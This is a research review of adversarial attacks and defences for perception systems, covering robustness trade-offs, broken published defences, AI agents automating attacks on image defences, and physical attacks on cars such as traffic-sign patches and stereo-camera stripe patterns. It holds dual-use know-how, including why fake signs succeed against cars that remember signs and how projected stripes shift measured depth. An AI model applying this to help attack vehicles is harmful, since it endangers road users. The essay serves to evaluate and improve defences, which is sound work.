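A defence against one attack seems to help against others in the same family, but less against attacks outside it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes limited gains from efforts to widen this protection through training on several attacks, new objectives, larger models and ensembles.

### A task where resisting one attack means failing another

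Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks no training method protects well, so weak protection does not always mean that the right method has yet to be found. In their simplest example, each input has one strong reading and many weak ones. The following numbers fit their conditions.

The label is "pedestrian" (+1) or "background" (−1), each half the time. The strong reading equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the 10,000 weak readings averages +0.02 for a pedestrian and −0.02 for background, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak reading barely predicts the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages ±200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

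An $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every reading by up to 0.04. This can't reverse the strong reading, but it can move every weak average from +0.02 to −0.02. An $\ell_1$ attacker may make changes that add up to 2, which is enough to turn the strong reading from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. If each attacker makes exactly these changes, the two obvious classifiers do as follows:

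| Classifier uses | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reading | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Sum of weak readings | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

In each row, the accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this holds for every possible classifier, however clever:

1. Take a pedestrian and apply the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The strong reading still looks like a pedestrian, and the weak ones now look like background.
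2. Take background and apply the $\ell_1$ attack. The strong reading now looks like a pedestrian, and the weak ones still look like background.
3. These two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so nothing in the data can tell them apart. If the classifier answers "pedestrian" on a share $p$ of them, it is right on a share $p$ of the first kind and $1-p$ of the second.
4. The same goes for the opposite mixture, with a background-like strong reading and pedestrian-like weak ones. Let $q$ be the share of these on which the classifier answers "pedestrian".

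The two accuracies are therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - p),$$

and they add up to 1. Average accuracy can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could get by always answering "pedestrian". A second theorem gives nearly the same result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts.

The result holds only if the attacks are strong enough. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker could change each reading by only 0.01, the sum of the weak readings would still be right 84% of the time under that attack and about 97.6% of the time under the $\ell_1$ attack. The result also depends on having no third source of information. A reading that neither attacker can alter would remove the conflict, which is the reason to add another sensor.

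The classifier in the proof must also always give an answer. Suppose it could instead raise an alarm whenever the strong reading disagrees with the sum of the weak ones. It would raise false alarms on about 7% of clean inputs, but either attack alone would cause an unflagged error at most about 5% of the time. The attacker could still trigger alarms at will and defeat the check by using both attacks together. The theorem limits what training can do in this task but does not rule out consistency checks.

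### Whether real models show the conflict

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. On CIFAR-10, they found a conflict, but a much milder one. Separate models reached 71.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 66.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks, so without a conflict a single model could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best single model reached 61.1%. Its average over the two attacks was only three points higher, at 64.1%, so most images it got right under one attack it also got right under the other. This overlap would be unlikely if the features that resist each attack excluded each other.

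Part of the loss may also come from the training method. The rotation attack left black pixels at the edges of the image, so a model could have recognised the attack and switched to features that survive rotation. Tramèr and Boneh point out that such a model would have had the best possible average accuracy, but training did not produce it. The later studies of spam and malware filters show only that protection against one kind of attack failed to carry over to others, not that it rules out protection against them. For small perturbations of natural images, a forced trade-off of a few points seems plausible, but a complete one doesn't.

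### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

In learning theory, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) drop the assumption that attacks share anything. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, they show that what a defender could learn by interacting with the attacker depends on the kind of access the defender has.

The guarantees depend on the Littlestone dimension $L$, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. Suppose the model only has to find the right brightness cut-off among 1,024 possibilities. Each mistake can rule out half of those remaining, so $L$ is 10. With infinitely many cut-offs, $L$ would be infinite and the guarantees would no longer apply.

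The strongest kind of access is a perfect attack oracle. The defender submits a model and a labelled image, and the oracle either returns a perturbation that fools the model or confirms that none exists. The defender goes through the training images, updates the model whenever the oracle finds a perturbation, and stops after a full pass without one. This resembles adversarial training, but with a proven bound on the error. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the cut-off example needs roughly 260 training images and 2,600 queries, ignoring constant factors. A more elaborate method can need far fewer images, but the number of queries may grow exponentially.

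Building a perfect oracle requires specifying the perturbation set, and searching that set completely is usually infeasible. Real attack programs such as projected gradient descent miss some perturbations. With an imperfect attacker, the defender can keep updating until one model survives enough attacks in a row, about 106 in the example. The guarantee covers only that attacker, and only if its methods don't change. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might easily defeat the resulting model.

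The third kind of access is to a real attacker after deployment. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the perturbed input, learns its true label and updates the model. The number of successful attacks then never exceeds $L$, regardless of the perturbation set or how the attacker adapts. This gives some theoretical support to the idea, raised by the tests in Continual Adversarial Defense, that updates might eventually become unnecessary. But $L$ can be very large. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has at most $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so we know only that its $L$ is at most 320 million.

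The bound on successful attacks also requires at least one available model to resist every attack perfectly, and none does in the pedestrian example above. For such cases, Montasser and colleagues' simpler method guarantees an error of at most about twice the best achievable. The best achievable error in the example is at least 50%, so the guarantee allows an error of about 100% and is uninformative.

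A defender can do better if the true perturbation set is one of a finite number of known candidates, as *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) assumes. The defender runs one learner for each candidate, follows the majority, drops any learner that makes a mistake and starts again when none are left. The number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If $L$ is 10, doubling the list from 16 to 32 adds about 11 mistakes. The list can therefore be long, but it has to include the true set, and a new attack type probably won't be on it. The defender also has to see the clean input after each round, which a car on the road can't do.

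*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that learning is also possible if the candidate sets nest inside one another and the defender has an attack oracle. Pixel limits of increasing size nest in this way, but a warp, a patch and a mirror do not.

### Stripes and stray light

Most of the evidence for shared structure comes from attacks that follow gradients, including all 19 that Kaufmann and colleagues built for the revised ImageNet-UA. Tramèr and Boneh's results on handwritten digits show how misleading evidence from such attacks can be. Under an $\ell_2$ gradient attack, a model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 78.1% accuracy, better than the 74.7% of a model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Under an attack that used only the models' final answers, the first model's accuracy fell to 14.0%, while the second's was 81.7%.

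Physical attacks often need no optimisation. The table covers two such attacks, stripes painted to look like a lane marking and the pulsed light that darkens an HDR frame, alongside small optimised pixel changes. Its entries are inferred from how each attack works, and most are untested.

| Assumption | Small pixel changes | Painted stripes | Pulsed light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful features survive | Yes, visible ones | Yes, but false ones join them | Not in a black frame |
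| Perturbation follows gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Input is far from normal data | Slightly | No | Yes, but so are some clean frames |
| Attack covers a small area | No | If the stripe is short | No |
| Physics or another sensor disagrees | Only with a second sensor | Only with a map or similar record | Yes, between exposures |

No assumption holds in all three columns. The stripes are especially hard to explain in terms of non-robust features, because a lane marking is a robust feature. A model that relied only on what people can see would still follow the marking.

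Gradient alignment depends more on the size of a perturbation than on how the attacker found it. In the earlier example with a million pixel values, changes of 0.01 closed the gap between the logits only if all of them pushed the right way. An attacker who found that perturbation by trial and error would have needed the same alignment. With changes of 0.1, only 55% need to push the right way, and the share is even lower for larger changes. A check like NoiFi's might therefore catch small perturbations from any source but miss large ones such as bright light or paint.

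For pulsed light, the check between exposures described earlier gives the last row some experimental support. But the check's designers already knew about the attack, so their results don't show whether a defender who didn't know about it would have looked for that inconsistency.

### An observation that would settle the matter

The stricter test suggested earlier, in which a frozen defence faces only attack types published later, could settle the disagreement if the developers also stated in advance which property they expect attacks to share. Other researchers would then apply the new attacks, including physical ones that use no gradients, and record whether each one has that property. They would also test an undefended model and let the attacker adapt to the defence.

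If the defence beat the undefended model by a wide margin even on attacks unlike any its developers had considered, that would be strong evidence that different attacks share a structure. If it helped only against attacks with the stated property, the property would be real, but the defence couldn't be relied on against attacks without it. If it worked equally well whether or not attacks had the property, the developers would have misunderstood why their defence works.

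Several of the defences described here date from 2022 or earlier, and the attacks on HDR exposures, thermal calibration and LiDAR optics all date from 2026. Researchers could therefore test these defences now by running the old code, unchanged, on recordings of the new attacks. Testing a consistency check against the HDR attack would require recordings of the separate exposures, but the finished frames would be enough to test a filter or an adversarially trained model.

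## What attackers know and can do outside the laboratory

The test just proposed lets the attacker adapt to the defence, but researchers disagree about how much that attacker should know. Many test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. Others doubt that such attackers exist outside research papers and would rather measure which attacks succeed against real products. This choice can reverse the conclusion about whether an attack works. For example, one published method of hiding traffic signs fooled unfamiliar models about 90% of the time in its original tests, but failed on every commercial car in a later study.

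### The case for an all-knowing attacker

The strict test rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, which the designers of fMTD also followed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) allow a defender to keep a small secret, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The random timing of a LiDAR's pulses is a good secret by this standard, because it changes with every pulse. The weights of a traffic-sign model are a poor one, because the car's owner can query the model by showing it any number of signs and watching the dashboard, and after a leak the manufacturer might need months to replace the model in every car.

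A strict test can be useful even if nobody attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. But a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, at 30 frames a second, would encounter that failure about 108 times a day. A tester who searches for the worst input has a better chance of finding the failure before it happens on the road.

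The strongest argument is the record of published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed without proof that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven gave attackers no useful gradient, for instance because they included a step that has no gradient or drew random numbers for each input. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the random draws. The other two defences used adversarial training, one of which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

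Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attackers. The share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

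One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. If two outputs are 0.50 and 0.49 and only one is kept, raising the second by 0.02 switches which one is kept and makes the model's scores jump. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. An attacker can instead try searching with only the model's scores. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as later happened with diffusion filters.

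Defences have continued to fail, most visibly DiffPure, whose accuracy has fallen. By 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but that no current defence is at once scalable, provable and robust in practice.

### How much of the testing AI agents can do

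Strict tests take expert time because each defence needs its own attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on the 2020 study, measured how well AI agents could do it. They collected 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return versions perturbed within a set limit. It succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

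The agent had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then extend that attack to many steps. The best single model in the first version of the study got 31 of the 51 published defences running, made 22 differentiable, and produced a useful one-step attack on 13 and a successful multi-step attack on 11. Old code caused much of the difficulty, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. Agents also failed to repair misleading gradients, a problem Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

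Newer models did better within months. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, presented in July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. These models are now well out of date, so current agents would probably break more. AI agents have also designed algorithms that attack language models more effectively than over 30 existing methods, and *Claudini* (2026) proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for a defence.

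A successful automated attack shows that this version of the defence is weak, but an attack may fail only because the agent couldn't install an old library. Even so, the earlier agents cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so developers have little excuse for not running one before publication, and attackers can run one too.

### The case for realism

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and they therefore want researchers to consider costs. For example, someone who wants to stop a driverless car can stand in front of it. An optimised perturbation is worth the effort only if it achieves something that simpler methods don't. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

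In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems. Research often assumed that attackers had too much access, such as the ability to send a model far more queries than real systems allow or to alter a large share of its training data. Yet all six kinds of attack in the survey, including perturbed inputs, were possible against some of the systems. The survey covered AI in general and may understate the exposure of sensors, because a company can stop strangers from sending data to its internal software but a carmaker can't stop them from putting things beside a road.

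Realists also argue that attacks succeed less often on the road than in the laboratory. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern that hides vehicles from detectors. In physical tests on a 1:18 scale model car, it succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, less than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones. A full-size car in traffic would add further differences. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection could still fail once tracking, planning and control were involved.

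### Thirty combinations on four cars

The best evidence of how realistic these attacks are comes from production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at NDSS in February 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that use printed patches to hide a sign from a car. They built each attack against two public detection models and tried the patches on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car recognised STOP signs, two recognised speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five pairings of car and sign. Six patches for each pairing gave 30 combinations.

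They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Every car recognised the clean signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average against unfamiliar models in the original papers was 51.6%. FTE never worked, although its original rate was 89.8%.

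Both successes were against the STOP sign recognition of the same car, one of two tested that read STOP signs. The low average is therefore less reassuring, because an attacker who could borrow that car for an afternoon would find the two patches that work and use one of them. With the best patch for each pairing of car and sign, the attacks succeeded in one of the five pairings, and they succeeded there every time.

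Three runs also can't establish that a combination is safe, because a patch that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023, but they tested one model from each of four brands, and that figure includes all the sales of five brands.

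### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and found a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Object trackers usually drop an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

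To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To fake a sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. If the car has $m$ chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each one, independently, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-p)^m, \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise the sign. A car that detects a sign from 30 metres, travels at 30 mph and needs 0.11 seconds has about 20 chances to memorise it. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success each time then works overall with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, while one that fakes a sign with 10% success each time works with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

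Real attacks also have weak spots. Against the models they were designed for, FTE hid a STOP sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car with a memory needs only the second stretch. Wang and colleagues used a version of the formula that allows for such differences to estimate how white-box attacks would do against cars that remember signs, at 25 to 35 mph. The results in per cent were:

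| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

SIB also includes a method for faking signs. It succeeds much less often than the hiding method when success is counted frame by frame. With memory taken into account, faking has the higher estimated success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. When the attacker has to rely on transfer, the estimates are 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. The tests on commercial cars covered only hiding, which memory makes harder, so the 6.67% figure does not measure how well fake signs work.

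Memory also changes what a defence has to do if the car remembers a sign after detecting it in a single frame. Suppose a patch hides a real sign in every frame, and a filter restores the sign in only 10% of them. Over 20 independent frames, the car still has an 88% chance of detecting the sign at least once. If the attacker instead displays a fake sign and the filter removes it from 90% of frames, the car has the same 88% chance of detecting the fake. The same filter could therefore be excellent against an attack that hides signs and nearly useless against one that adds them.

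These figures assume that an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at another, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames look alike. If an attack instead works at every moment or at none, hiding succeeds 90% of the time and faking 10%, the same as for a car with no memory. When a real car approaches a sign, the rates probably fall between these two extremes.

Test speed also affects how well an attack works. If a car needs a full second to memorise a sign that it can see from 30 metres, it has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A patch with a 90% success rate at each chance would succeed every time, and so hide the sign, in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues drove slowly on the roof for safety, which may have made the cars look more resistant than they would be on a road.

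Memory cannot fully explain the results either, because the vulnerable car kept signs in memory for at least a minute, and every attack failed on the one car that did not retain them. The cars' models must differ in other ways that nobody outside the companies can inspect.

### Stripes that move an obstacle

In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attack on commercial hardware can be simple and effective at the same time. Their target was the stereo camera, which uses two lenses side by side to measure distance. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. For a shift of $s$ pixels, the distance is

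$$Z = \frac{FB}{s},$$

where $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

Repeating patterns make the matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. If the stripes in this example are 4 pixels apart and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, the shift becomes 8 or 16 pixels and the measured distance 15 or 7.5 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues traced the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, and found that an attacker can control the false distance quite finely. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

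The attack requires no gradients and no knowledge of a particular neural network. It worked on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and a second commercial camera. In a driving test, it needed only half a second to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of another vehicle for that test. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

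The stripes probably succeeded where most of the sign patches failed for two reasons. First, stereo systems from different makers all have to match points between two images, whereas a sign patch built on a public model has to transfer to an unknown model. Second, the stripes create a false reading instead of suppressing a true one, so the attacker needs only about half a second (15 frames at 30 frames a second), while a patch that hides a sign has to keep working throughout the car's approach.

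Existing defences didn't stop the attack, so the team designed a new defence that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said they wanted to fix the root cause instead of training models on more examples of bad patterns. A strict evaluator would next test whether the defence still detects patterns that repeat slightly imperfectly.

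Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. "It becomes a safety problem," Rampazzi said. This weakens the realist argument about motives, because a carmaker has to deal with such fences whether or not anyone wants to harm its cars.

However, the study doesn't contradict the results on traffic signs. It used commercial cameras, but its driving framework was not the complete system of a production car. Such a car might cross-check the camera with radar, or it might brake just as hard.

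### Where each side should give way

An attack that defeats a model in the strict test, where the attacker knows everything about the model, may not make a car fail. A success rate averaged over frames can greatly overstate the threat from attacks that hide objects and greatly understate the threat from attacks that fake them. The attacker in the strict test is also limited to the perturbations the test allows. *DepthVanish* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on stereo depth were mostly digital and white-box. In those attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the model but could not change the physical obstacle, for example by painting stripes on it.

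Carlini and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2019. They accepted that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats, but argued that a model which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That seems right for an attacker with enough time and freedom, but they didn't specify how much is enough. Some Wi-Fi attacks nearly stopped working once they had to behave like real radio signals, which suggests that the amount varies a good deal.

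Realists should not treat the 6.67% success rate as the risk to a car, because it comes from testing six patches per sign that nobody had adapted to the cars. Wang and colleagues know of no general way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems, which protects those systems for now. But a determined attacker can buy a car and experiment on it, and AI agents are making the software part of that work easier. The argument that attackers prefer simple methods is also less reassuring after the stereo study, in which the simple method worked.

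### Field tests that would decide between them

The most direct test would give a skilled team one of the four cars, a closed track and a fixed budget, and let it adapt its attacks to the car's responses. The team would then try its best attack on a second car of the same model, in different light and at normal speed. If the success rate stayed near 7% after three months of work, the secrecy of the perception model would be real protection, and realists would be right to count it. The strict test would be the better guide if the rate rose towards the white-box figures. The same team should try fake signs as well as hidden ones.

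A second experiment would test whether laboratory scores are a good way to judge defences. Researchers could install ten defences in turn on a test vehicle with open software, score each one against an all-knowing attacker in the laboratory, and then measure how often physical attacks changed the vehicle's behaviour on a track. The ranking of the defences matters more than the absolute numbers, which would surely differ. If the same defences do best in both settings, developers can keep using the cheaper laboratory test. If the rankings are unrelated, reliance on strict laboratory scores is misdirecting research. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform that links a driving simulator to physical vehicles and includes ten physical attacks, could help researchers choose which conditions to test on the track.

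Both experiments need more than three runs per attack. Testers need 59 runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues took over two hours to complete 42 runs, so 59 would take about three hours. Each combination of car, sign and patch would need an afternoon of steady light, and repeating all 30 would take about a month of sunny afternoons.
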